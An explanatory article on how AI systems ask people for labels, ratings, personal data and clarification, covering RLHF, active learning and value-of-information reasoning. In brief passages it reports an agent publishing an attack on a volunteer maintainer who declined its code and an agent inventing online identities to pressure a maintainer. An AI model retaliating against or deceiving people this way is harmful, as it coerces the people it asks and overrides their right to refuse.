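# How AI Systems Ask People for Data, Labels and Expertise, and What Pressure Is Legitimate

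## Who asks, who answers and who benefits

AI systems depend on people during and after training. People sort the examples a system learns from, rate its answers, correct its mistakes, tell it about themselves and approve its actions. For a long time, engineers and their employers made nearly all the requests for this help, but now the software often asks a particular person directly. Researchers in machine learning, economics, ethics and law have each studied some of the resulting questions: which answers are worth asking for, what to pay for them, and how hard anyone may push a person who would rather not answer.

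Real AI systems make requests like these three. A model in training draws a doubtful outline around a possible tumour on a scan, and the software sends the scan to a doctor to correct the outline. A chatbot asks a user's age before it answers a question. An agent writes a change to a free software library and asks the library's volunteer maintainer to approve it.

### The basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training to fit examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The tumour outliner and the language model underneath a chatbot are both models. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a language model that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or editing code, with little supervision. The same model can serve as an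 assistant or an agent, depending on what it can access and how closely people supervise it. A request is any act by which an AI system, or the organisation behind it, asks a person for something it needs, including through a pop-up or a job advertisement.

A label is a person's judgement attached to an example, such as "spam" or "answer A is better", from which a model learns. Labels involve judgement even when they seem to record plain facts. In *Merlin Plus*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a public collection of CT scans with tumours outlined in nine organs and checked how far two radiologists agreed on 90 of the outlines. The Dice score they used is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so identical outlines score 100% and outlines that don't overlap score zero. The average was 53%, which for two outlines of equal size means that they shared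 only about half their volume. A model trained on one radiologist's outlines may well learn different tumour boundaries from a model trained on another's. The comparable figure for pancreatic tumours, from earlier work, is 86%, and Bassi and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard the tumours in their collection are to see on CT.

Labelling can also take little effort. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 radiologists from 10 institutions looked at chest X-rays beside findings that a language model had extracted from the written reports, and clicked "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". Three radiologists judged each study without seeing one another's answers. The field of active learning studies which examples are worth an expert's time. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes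 the aim as getting the best model from a limited number of labels.

### How ratings become an assistant's behaviour

The best-known kind of label for assistants is a comparison between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with the help of 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

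The starting point is a language model that merely continues whatever text it receives. Developers first train it on good answers until it reliably responds to questions; the InstructGPT contractors wrote such answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts. Next, people compare. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, a person marks which is better, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a single number, its score. The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

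P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1 / 1.22 is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of the other answers.

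To train the reward model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the person picks A and 1.70 if the person picks B, and training adjusts the two scores about four and a half times as strongly for B. An unexpected judgement therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, which is useful if the rater noticed something but harmful if the rater was just tired.

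In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels, because the reward model, trained on the contractors' preferences, now scored answers in their place. Raters preferred the answers of a resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

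It is less clear which preferences the assistant has learned to satisfy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using. Lambert lists some unwelcome ones, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the rater's own opinions, and leaves open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". If a hurried rater rewards answers that look thorough at a glance, the assistant will learn to produce them. The conditions under which people answer therefore matter to the quality of the system as well as to the people.

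RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and a good share of preference labels come from other models or automatic checks, so companies don't have to ask people for those. Ordinary users are among the people who still supply labels. Chat applications sometimes show two answers and ask the user to pick one. The user does the same thing in each application, but Lambert notes that some companies train on these choices while others only use them to compare models.

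### Four roles

It helps to distinguish the system that words a request, the organisation that wants the answer, the person who answers, and the people who benefit. When a colleague asks for the time, the colleague fills every role except answering. Requests from AI systems usually divide these roles among more parties.

| | The scan | The user's age | The code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the request | Annotation software showing the model's outline | ChatGPT's prompt, then an outside company's screens | The agent |
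| Wants the answer | A research team | OpenAI | Whoever runs the agent |
| Answers | A radiologist | The user | A volunteer maintainer |
| Stands to benefit | Researchers, later perhaps patients | Teenagers, OpenAI, adults who regain features | The agent's operator, and the library's users if the code is good |

In the medical case, if the data leads to better detection, it will mostly help people who have not yet had a scan and who take no part in the exchange. The collection that Bassi and colleagues extended holds scans of 18,317 patients, taken between 2012 and 2018. Four radiologists corrected the outlines, and the results are public so that other researchers can train models on them. Inside a hospital, the people who ask, answer and benefit can be more closely connected. *MAIA* (2025) describes a platform on which a developer trains an imaging model, radiologists see and correct its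 predictions, and the corrections are used to retrain it. Its designers plan for every approved or corrected prediction to trigger retraining automatically. A radiologist checking a patient's scan would then also be supplying training data with the same click.

ChatGPT estimates a user's age before asking for proof of it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model guesses whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the hours at which the person is active. Where the model is unsure, the company defaults to the more protective version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whom the model has misjudged gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, a separate company, collects a live selfie or a government ID, deletes it within seven days, and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated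 age.

The safeguards exist for teenagers, but only adults have any reason to go through verification, so adults hand over passport photos for a scheme that protects someone else. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" and a worthy tradeoff. The same article places the announcement after a wave of lawsuits over teenage suicides, so the company also has its own interest in learning users' ages.

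The link between who asks, who answers and who benefits is weakest in the code case. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes an agent that asked for approval of a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library that Shambaugh helps maintain as a volunteer. Shambaugh writes that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is in practice "impossible". The operator later came forward anonymously. By the operator's account, which Shambaugh published in a follow-up, the agent ran with very little guidance and used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator wanted an agent that contributed code, but it is hard to name anyone who wanted that particular approval.

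The person answering often cannot tell who is asking, and agents are not the only cause. Data workers, who are paid to label and rate material for AI, regularly work for clients whose names they do not know. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found this at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, where projects have names like Jellyfish Rubrics and one worker said discussing the client's identity was "strictly forbidden". A company may have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy, since a client's name could reveal an unreleased product. Askers can also pose as someone else, as when AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, caught an agent inventing online identities to press a maintainer for approval. In both situations, the person cannot check the request in the easiest way, by considering who sent it and what they want.

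### Pressure, in a neutral sense

People who ask for things usually do more than explain why they need them. They also pay, send reminders, make agreeing easy or attach conditions. Pressure is any feature of a request, beyond the reasons given for it, that makes refusing less attractive or complying more attractive. Telling people that their corrections will help a model find bladder tumours only gives them a reason, whereas paying them for the corrections is pressure, as is restricting an account until its owner proves their age.

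The definition is deliberately wide enough to include convenience. When Bassi and colleagues timed a radiologist on 20 scans, correcting the model's draft took an average of 3 minutes for scans with only small tumours, compared with 16 minutes for drawing from scratch. For scans with larger tumours, the averages were 18 and 52 minutes. A request for 3 minutes is easier to grant than a request for 16, even though the reasons are the same.

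A wage, a restricted account and a threat are all forms of pressure, because each changes what happens to a person if they agree or refuse. Many readers will object to calling a fair wage "pressure", since in everyday speech the word implies wrongdoing. But people disagree about which cases are wrong, and calling only the bad ones "pressure" and the rest "incentives" would assume an answer. Calling something pressure here doesn't imply that it is strong or illegitimate. A generous salary can be strong pressure and still be proper, and a false deadline is a lie even if it hardly influences anyone.

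### What to ask of any request

Five questions bring out most of what matters.

1. Who benefits? The answer should include people outside the exchange, such as later patients or the users of a library, and it should cover how the gains compare with what the person answering gives up.

2. What does refusal cost? A ChatGPT user who ignores the ordinary prompt keeps the account, with extra content safeguards, some limits on features and, as it happens, no advertisements. A data worker who turns down a task may lose the income from it. For Shambaugh, refusing the code led to a published attack by the agent.

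3. What does answering reveal, and what comes out anyway? A date of birth gives away less than a photograph of an ID card, and a correction to a tumour outline says almost nothing about the radiologist's private life. But silence does not always keep information back. OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once the user has verified it, so someone who declines to verify remains subject to guesses drawn from the topics they discuss and the times at which they do so.

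4. Are the stated reasons true, and do they cover the uses that matter? Customers who tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's test interface saw a recurring notice that their data could go into training further models. A user who picks the better of two answers may have no such notice, and may reasonably take the choice for a way of getting a better reply.

5. Can the person say no and be left alone? This is separate from the cost of refusing, because a request can carry no penalty and still come back every day. The radiologists who checked chest X-rays chose for themselves how many studies to review, and could stop after any of them. A prompt that offers only "yes" and "later" has no place to record a refusal.

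## Active learning: how a model chooses what people should label

Outlining the tumours on a single scan from scratch can take a radiologist most of an hour, so a team has good reason to choose carefully which scans to send. In active learning, the model makes that choice. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the field's central hypothesis, which is that an algorithm allowed to choose its own data will "perform better with less training".

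### The loop

Most projects begin with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and then repeat a cycle:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Score every unlabelled example by how much its label would probably help.
3. Send the highest-scoring example, or a batch of them, to a person.
4. Add the answer to the labelled set and retrain.
5. Stop if the money has run out or the model is good enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

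A simple example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose 1,000 points are sorted along a line. Every point up to some unknown position belongs to class 0, every point after it belongs to class 1, and the task is to find that position. Someone who labels from left to right may need all 1,000 labels. Software that asks about the middle point can rule out half the possible positions with one answer, then ask about the middle of what remains. There are 1,001 possible positions, counting both ends, and ten answers can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024, so ten labels are always enough. Settles explains that, for this kind of problem, the number of randomly chosen labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error rate, while the number of well-chosen labels grows only with log(1/ε). Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of random labels needed but adds only about one well-chosen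 label.

The ten answers have to be right, though, because each one matters more when there are fewer of them. Suppose the change comes after point 800, and the person answers the first question wrong, putting point 500 in class 1. The search then covers only the points before 500, so it places the boundary just before point 500 and misclassifies all 301 points from 500 to 800. If all 1,000 points had been labelled, the same mistake would stand out against 999 correct labels.

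Real gains are smaller. In one of Settles's examples, a model learns to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000. After 30 labels, it reaches 81% accuracy if it chose which posts to label and 73% if they were picked at random. Most published comparisons favour active learning, though Settles admits this may partly reflect which results get published. In some studies, active learning needed more labels than random selection did. The chosen examples also suit the model that chose them, so if the team later switches to a different type of model, some of the annotators' work may be less useful.

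### Rules for scoring examples

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose label the current model is least able to predict. The usual measure is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y for example x, and the sum runs over all possible labels. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. Suppose a spam filter gives three unlabelled messages, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 of being spam. Their entropies are 1.00, 0.47 and 0.97 bits, so the software sends A, which has the highest entropy, to a person.

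Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and picks the example on which they disagree most. One measure is the entropy of their votes:

−Σ (V(y) / C) log₂ (V(y) / C)

V(y) is the number of models voting for label y, and C is the size of the committee. If four models split two to two, the score is 1 bit. A three-to-one split gives 0.81 bits, and a unanimous vote gives 0. According to Settles, committees of two or three models already work well.

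Another version of the committee rule averages how far each model's probabilities lie from the committee's mean, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose one model gives a message a 0.9 probability of being spam and another gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the score is 0.53 bits. If both models give it 0.5, the mean is the same but the score is zero. Plain entropy is 1 bit in both cases. In the first case, the models have learned different things, and a label could settle which is right. In the second, the message may simply be ambiguous, and the person who receives it may be no better able to classify it than the models are.

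Expected error reduction estimates what a label would do for everything else in the pool. For each candidate x and each label y it might get, the software adds the pair to the training set, retrains, and adds up the errors it now expects on the other examples u:

score(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × Σ_u [1 − P₊(ŷ | u)]

P₊ is the retrained model's probability, and ŷ is the label that model considers most likely for u. A person labels the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose the filter gives message C a 0.6 probability of being spam, and retraining would leave 20 expected errors if C is spam and 30 if it isn't. C's score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24. If message A would leave 28 either way, C is the better message to ask about, even though the filter is less sure about A. This happens when A is unusual and C resembles hundreds of other messages. The method is close to calculating the value of information,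 a concept from decision theory that comes up again when an assistant has to decide whether to interrupt a user. It also takes a lot of computation, since choosing one message from 1,000 candidates with two possible labels requires retraining the model 2,000 times.

All of these rules assume that people can make sense of the candidates. Settles recounts an early experiment by Lang and Baum in which the software generated images of handwritten characters for people to classify. Many of the images showed unrecognisable hybrids of characters. Drawing questions from a pool of real examples avoids this problem.

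### What the theory assumes about the person

Textbook active learning assumes an idealised person at step 3. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes this person as a single all-knowing annotator who never tires and charges the same for every question. The survey reviews about 60 methods that drop at least one of these assumptions.

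Price is the easiest part to drop. A label may cost the same every time, as on crowdsourcing sites that pay a fixed rate per item. The cost may instead depend on who answers, on the question, or on both, as when people on different hourly wages need different amounts of time. Suppose message A is a long email that takes four minutes to judge, and the others take one minute each:

| Message | Entropy (bits) | Minutes to label | Bits per minute |
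|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |

When the software counts time, it sends C instead, and A drops from first place to last. This makes sense because four messages like C would take as long as A and could supply nearly four times the information, provided they don't all teach the model the same thing.

However, dividing an example's informativeness by its labelling time did not reliably beat random selection in experiments that Settles and colleagues ran on several language tasks, even when the software had the true labelling times. A likely reason is that informative examples are often hard and therefore slow to label, so the division favours quick, uninformative ones. On some of the same data, methods that treated every label as taking the same time also did no better than random selection.

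A more careful approach puts labelling and mistakes in the same currency. Herde and colleagues state the goal as choosing questions, and people to answer them, so as to minimise

misclassification cost + annotation cost

within a budget. Settles describes a voicemail experiment that priced labelling at one cent per second of audio and each misfiled message at $10. A two-minute message then costs $1.20 to label, and is worth asking about only if the label should prevent more than 0.12 errors. Settles doubts that every application allows such a conversion, and it is hard to see what the dollar price of a missed tumour would be.

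Software that doesn't assume people are always right can train a second model to estimate how likely each annotator is to answer each question correctly, then choose the question and the person together. Which questions suit an annotator can depend on expertise. In a project to document a rare language, an expert worked more efficiently on examples selected because the model was uncertain about them, while a novice did better with random ones. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) extends the matching to mood and fatigue. This could spare tired people the hardest items, but the paper's stated aim is to predict performance. The method also requires information about how annotators feel, and it might leave those paid per item with less work.

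Other methods change the question or the time allowed for it. *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, by Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, describes software that sets a time budget for each item and interrupts the expert when it runs out. People can also label features, such as whether the word "puck" helps to identify posts about sport, and they often find this easier than judging whole documents. Herde and colleagues define an annotation as any reply to a query, including "I have no idea!" Software built on that definition can learn from a refusal instead of requiring the person to guess a class label.

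### What it is like to be queried

In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker studied astronomy texts in which two people had each marked the named entities. The annotators agreed less and spent more time per word or symbol on text that an algorithm had selected. Halving the number of labels would therefore save less than half the hours, and the remaining labels would be less certain.

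People may still prefer a learner that asks questions to one that doesn't. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use coloured paper shapes to teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot named Simon. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle on top of any square. Simon chose its questions by committee, and each person taught it under four arrangements: it asked no questions, it asked after every example, it asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being useful, or it asked only when the teacher said, "do you have any questions?"

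With the silent robot, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. The robot learned significantly better in all three arrangements with questions, with no significant difference between them, and people rated it as more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions. They also overestimated how much the silent robot had learned. Everyone taught the silent robot first, and each arrangement used a different concept, so the study can't fully separate the effect of questions from practice, and I would not rely on the exact size of the gap.

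Teaching was easy when the robot asked questions constantly (one participant "didn't have to think"), but some people felt bombarded or sidelined. Given a choice, two thirds chose a robot that waited for an invitation to ask over one that decided when to ask. Yet people answered a larger share of the questions when the robot asked constantly than under either of the other two arrangements. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that those two arrangements produced more useless questions, which teachers noticed and declined, and that teachers who had taken charge early were reluctant to give up control. Whatever the cause, a high response rate is poor evidence that people are content with how often they are asked.

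The form of the question matters too. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz compared requests for a label, requests for a demonstration, and questions about which features of a task matter. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of participants called the feature questions the smartest.

### Language models in the loop

Language models can now take over any step that used to need a person or a hand-written rule. In the methods that Xia and colleagues review, a language model labels a starting set, which solves the old problem that an untrained model cannot usefully choose which examples to ask about. It can rank the pool by likely usefulness, or answer the same question several times and use the spread of its answers to measure uncertainty. It can also write new examples instead of choosing existing ones. This approach failed with handwriting, but generated text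 is far more likely to be readable. Finally, it can supply the labels, in which case the budget in step 5 must cover the model's running costs as well as wages.

Many of these designs still involve people. Some apply active learning to RLHF by selecting which pairs of chatbot answers human raters should compare. Others divide the labelling between people and models. If the model labels whatever it is confident about, people are left with a smaller and harder share of the work.

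Practice had changed less than research when Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. The paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, but its 144 complete responses date from December 2024 and January 2025, so its findings about large models are nearly two years old. Of the respondents, 63 had used active learning, and 33 described a project since 2020 in which humans did the labelling.

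Uncertainty sampling, one of the oldest rules, was still the most popular in those 33 projects. Most of the projects used small language models, and only two used a model with a billion or more parameters. 39% of respondents said they stopped when the budget ran out, and 30% when the model performed well enough on a separate set of trusted labels. Respondents judged 91% of the projects successful but called active learning effective in only 67%. Still, 28 of the 33 said they would use it again.

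The sample leans towards Europe and academia. Romberg and colleagues also sent personal invitations to 601 people who had published on active learning, and who probably think better of it than most. Most respondents were people who design such projects. The obstacle that users of the method named most often was handling hard annotation cases, which is a data quality problem for the project's designer but part of the annotator's everyday work.

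### Burdens outside the cost term

The entropy formula ranks examples by how uncertain the model is about them, and does not include the effort needed to label them. Examples that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so people receive mostly borderline cases. When pay per item is fixed, slower items lower a worker's hourly earnings. At 20 cents a message, a worker earns $12 an hour on messages that take one minute each to label, but $3 an hour on messages like A, which take four. The requester pays 20 cents either way, so software that minimises the requester's bill does not favour the quicker messages.

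Adding time to the cost term fixes that case but not others. Suppose message C is a graphic threat of violence. It still takes one minute to label, so it scores 0.97 bits per minute and is still sent out first. If the designer adds two minutes of recovery time to the labeling time, its score falls to 0.32, and the harmless message B, at 0.47, is sent out instead. Someone has to decide how much an unpleasant minute should count, because no measurement determines the two-minute figure, and leaving out recovery time amounts to setting it at zero.

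A person who labels 300 difficult messages may well be better off than one who labels 3,000 mostly obvious ones. Settles notes that labelling thousands of documents can be tedious and redundant, and some experts would rather spend their time on cases that need an expert. I find this defence of active learning persuasive for a radiologist who can stop at any time. I find it much less persuasive for a worker who has to clear a queue to be paid, because the employer gets the hours saved and the worker's remaining hours get harder.

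Labellers could say which items wear them out, but they seldom design the system. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues observe in *Power to the People* (2014) that even the experts who will use a model usually have little part in building it. Provided workers are still paid for the items they skip, a button marked "skip: too distressing" would let the software learn to account for distress when it chooses items, as it already learns from labelling times.

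## When an assistant's question is worth the interruption

An assistant asks a clarifying question, before or during a task, to learn something the instructions left open, such as which of two meanings the user had in mind or which file holds the data. The answer should help the person who gives it, often within minutes, whereas an answer in active learning improves a model that will mostly serve other people later. Each question takes some of the user's time and attention, so an assistant can fail its user by asking too much as well as too little.

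### The decision rule

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a flight to Portland. Judging by the conversation so far, the assistant gives Portland, Oregon a probability of 0.8 and Portland, Maine a probability of 0.2. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to measure what an answer would be worth:

value of information = Σ_y P(y) × max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)]

Here y is an answer the user might give, a is an action the assistant could take, U(a) is how well that action turns out for the user, and E is the expected value. The first term is how well the assistant's best action would turn out if it heard the user's answer first, averaged over the possible answers. The second term is how well its best action would turn out if it didn't ask. The assistant should ask if the difference is greater than the burden of asking.

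Suppose a correct booking scores 0, a wrong one scores −100, and asking a question subtracts 5. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to book Oregon, with an expected score of 0.2 × −100 = −20. If it knows the answer, it always books the right city and scores 0 before the deduction for asking. The answer is therefore worth 20, and asking leaves the user 15 better off on average.

Now suppose the airline lets the user undo a booking for 10. Booking Oregon without asking has an expected value of −2, so the answer is worth only 2, while asking still subtracts 5. The assistant should book Oregon and say clearly that it assumed Oregon. The user then has to correct one booking in five, whereas a question would interrupt them every time. At these probabilities, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than 25.

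The formula also rules out questions that would teach the assistant something without changing what it does. Suppose it asks whether the trip is for work. Two times in three, the answer raises the probability of Oregon to 0.9, and otherwise it lowers it to 0.6. The assistant books Oregon in both cases, so the expected loss is still 20 and the question is worth nothing. This is true even though the answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty from 0.72 bits of entropy to an average of 0.64.

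### Why uncertainty is not enough

Many systems decide whether to ask by measuring uncertainty alone. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) observe in *CLAIM* that different language models tend to agree about a clear query and disagree about a vague one. To build training data, they have several models answer the same query, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts in favor of asking. Another model judges whether the query lacks something essential, and if its judgment conflicts with the entropy result, a further model decides.

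If four out of five models assumed Oregon and one assumed Maine, the entropy would be 0.50 with natural logarithms, which is over the threshold. It would be the same whether or not the ticket was refundable, because the method has no term for the harm a mistake would do. It has no term for the burden of a question either, although Yang and colleagues recognise that needless questions make for a worse experience. An advantage is that nobody has to estimate the harm or the burden, which are hard to know when a stranger types "recommend some coffee shops".

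*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that accounts for the costs of asking a question. A language model lists several interpretations of a request and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts candidate questions, simulates the user's replies and estimates how good its best action would be after each reply. REVOIR asks the best question only if the estimated value of asking it, minus the costs, is higher than the value of acting immediately.

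In the ADAPT text simulation, an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and given some example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR. Without the example users, REVOIR roughly matched the agent that always asked while asking one eleventh as many questions, so most of that agent's questions seem not to have helped.

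A second experiment used ambiguous factual questions. In one version the assistant's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it, much as a refundable ticket can be returned. When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections fell. With every other method in that comparison, both the number of questions and the combined total rose.

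Language models played the users in both experiments. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which suggests that its reactions were plausible but gives little evidence of how irritating a real person would find the questions. The penalties for asking questions did not come from real people either. In the meal simulation, each question carried a nominal penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1. In the factual-question test, a message carried no penalty up to a set number of words and a steadily increasing one beyond it. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

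A coding assistant can sometimes test directly whether the answer to a question would matter. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that writes a program for each possible answer, then runs the programs to check whether they behave differently. If they don't, the assistant doesn't need to ask. In the paper's experiments, models that decided for themselves when to ask often missed necessary questions, while an older method that looked for disagreement among sampled programs asked many unnecessary ones.

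### Asking for the fact that is missing

Even a well-timed question is wasted if it is too vague to get the missing fact. In one test, the user wanted a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can set against future tax) from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A model working from a prompt asked for "more context". The simulated user repeated the question, and the model wrongly answered 131,028. A model trained to clarify asked which period the user meant. The user said 2019, and the model gave the right figure, 73,260.

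The example comes from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, whose training method, CIGAsk, rewards a question for what the reply contributes:

gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

Counterfactual information gain measures how much a user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the user only repeats the question, the gain is close to zero. A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the standard stays the same while the model in training changes. When Li, Wu and Meng let the model in training score its own questions, the score for its final answers fell from 0.80 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match in wording.

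Whether the answer helps also depends on what the assistant can do with it. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) contains 2,310 math problems, each missing exactly one necessary fact. A model had to ask for that fact in its own words, and another language model supplied it only if the request was specific enough. For example, "What is the missing value of a(1)?" would succeed, but a general request for help would not.

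| Model (no worked examples in the prompt) | Never got the fact | Got the fact, answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 19% | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20% | 11% | 69% |
| Grok-4.20 | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 39% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 57% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at getting the fact but only fourth at solving the problems. GPT-4o mini got the fact about as often as GPT-5.1 but then answered correctly less than a third of the time. A person using it would often be interrupted and still get a wrong answer. The value-of-information formula assumes that the assistant will act well on the reply, so an estimate that ignores the assistant's mistakes will favour asking too often.

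Four worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help. The models are several generations behind the current ones. Because every problem was missing a fact, the benchmark couldn't detect unnecessary questions. The model that held the facts may also have misjudged some requests, though an exact checker marked the final answers.

### When to ask during a long task

The Portland assistant makes one decision. An agent that spends an hour building a report makes hundreds, and each one may rest on an assumption the user would have corrected. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose an upper limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

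VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If an answer was worth 20 at the start and half of the actions since then relied on a guess about that fact, the answer is now worth at most 10, because those actions can't be undone.

To test this, the researchers took 84 tasks in tool use, office work and code repair, each with some information missing. The agents could not ask for it. Instead, the software inserted a user message with the missing fact at a chosen point in the task. That point was set relative to the number of actions the same model needed when it had full instructions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all three kinds of task, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only tool use, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of tasks the agents solved at least once in three attempts.

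| Missing fact | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, tool use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| A rule or limit, code repair | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In tool use, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and learning it late was no better than never learning it. A late message about the data source seems to have done harm. Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that putting off any kind of clarification beyond the midpoint is worse than never asking, but their own code-repair results contradict this, because an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task still did far better than one that never learned it. This is probably because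 an agent can rewrite code, so its earlier actions committed it less firmly than the formula assumes.

Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, and the office tasks were too hard for most agents, so those results show no clear pattern. The advice that still holds is to check the goal within the first few actions, especially if later steps will be hard to reverse.

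On their own, the agents did not do this. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, where the agents had a tool for asking questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from the success rates which habit of asking is better.

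Early questions also suit people who won't be available later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 software tasks from commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Of the requirements that the original clients revealed after their first message, 69% came out in the first quarter of the conversation. In the benchmark, an agent asks a simulated client all its questions before writing code.

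Asking raised the share of projects that passed every test from 6% to 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 5% to 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash. When the two models had complete requirements from the start, the shares were 75% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking. The gains are large partly because the tasks leave out details that no agent could guess. The agents also had instructions to ask, and the simulated client answered any number of questions, with another model checking each reply for accuracy. A real client may start to skim after answering 30 questions.

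### Guessing silently and asking too much

The CIGAsk experiments show how easily training can push a model either way. Li, Wu and Meng compared several versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial documents. The last column uses the same zero-to-one scale as before.

| How the model learned or was told to behave | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
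|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt: always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt: choose freely | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding only the answer | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
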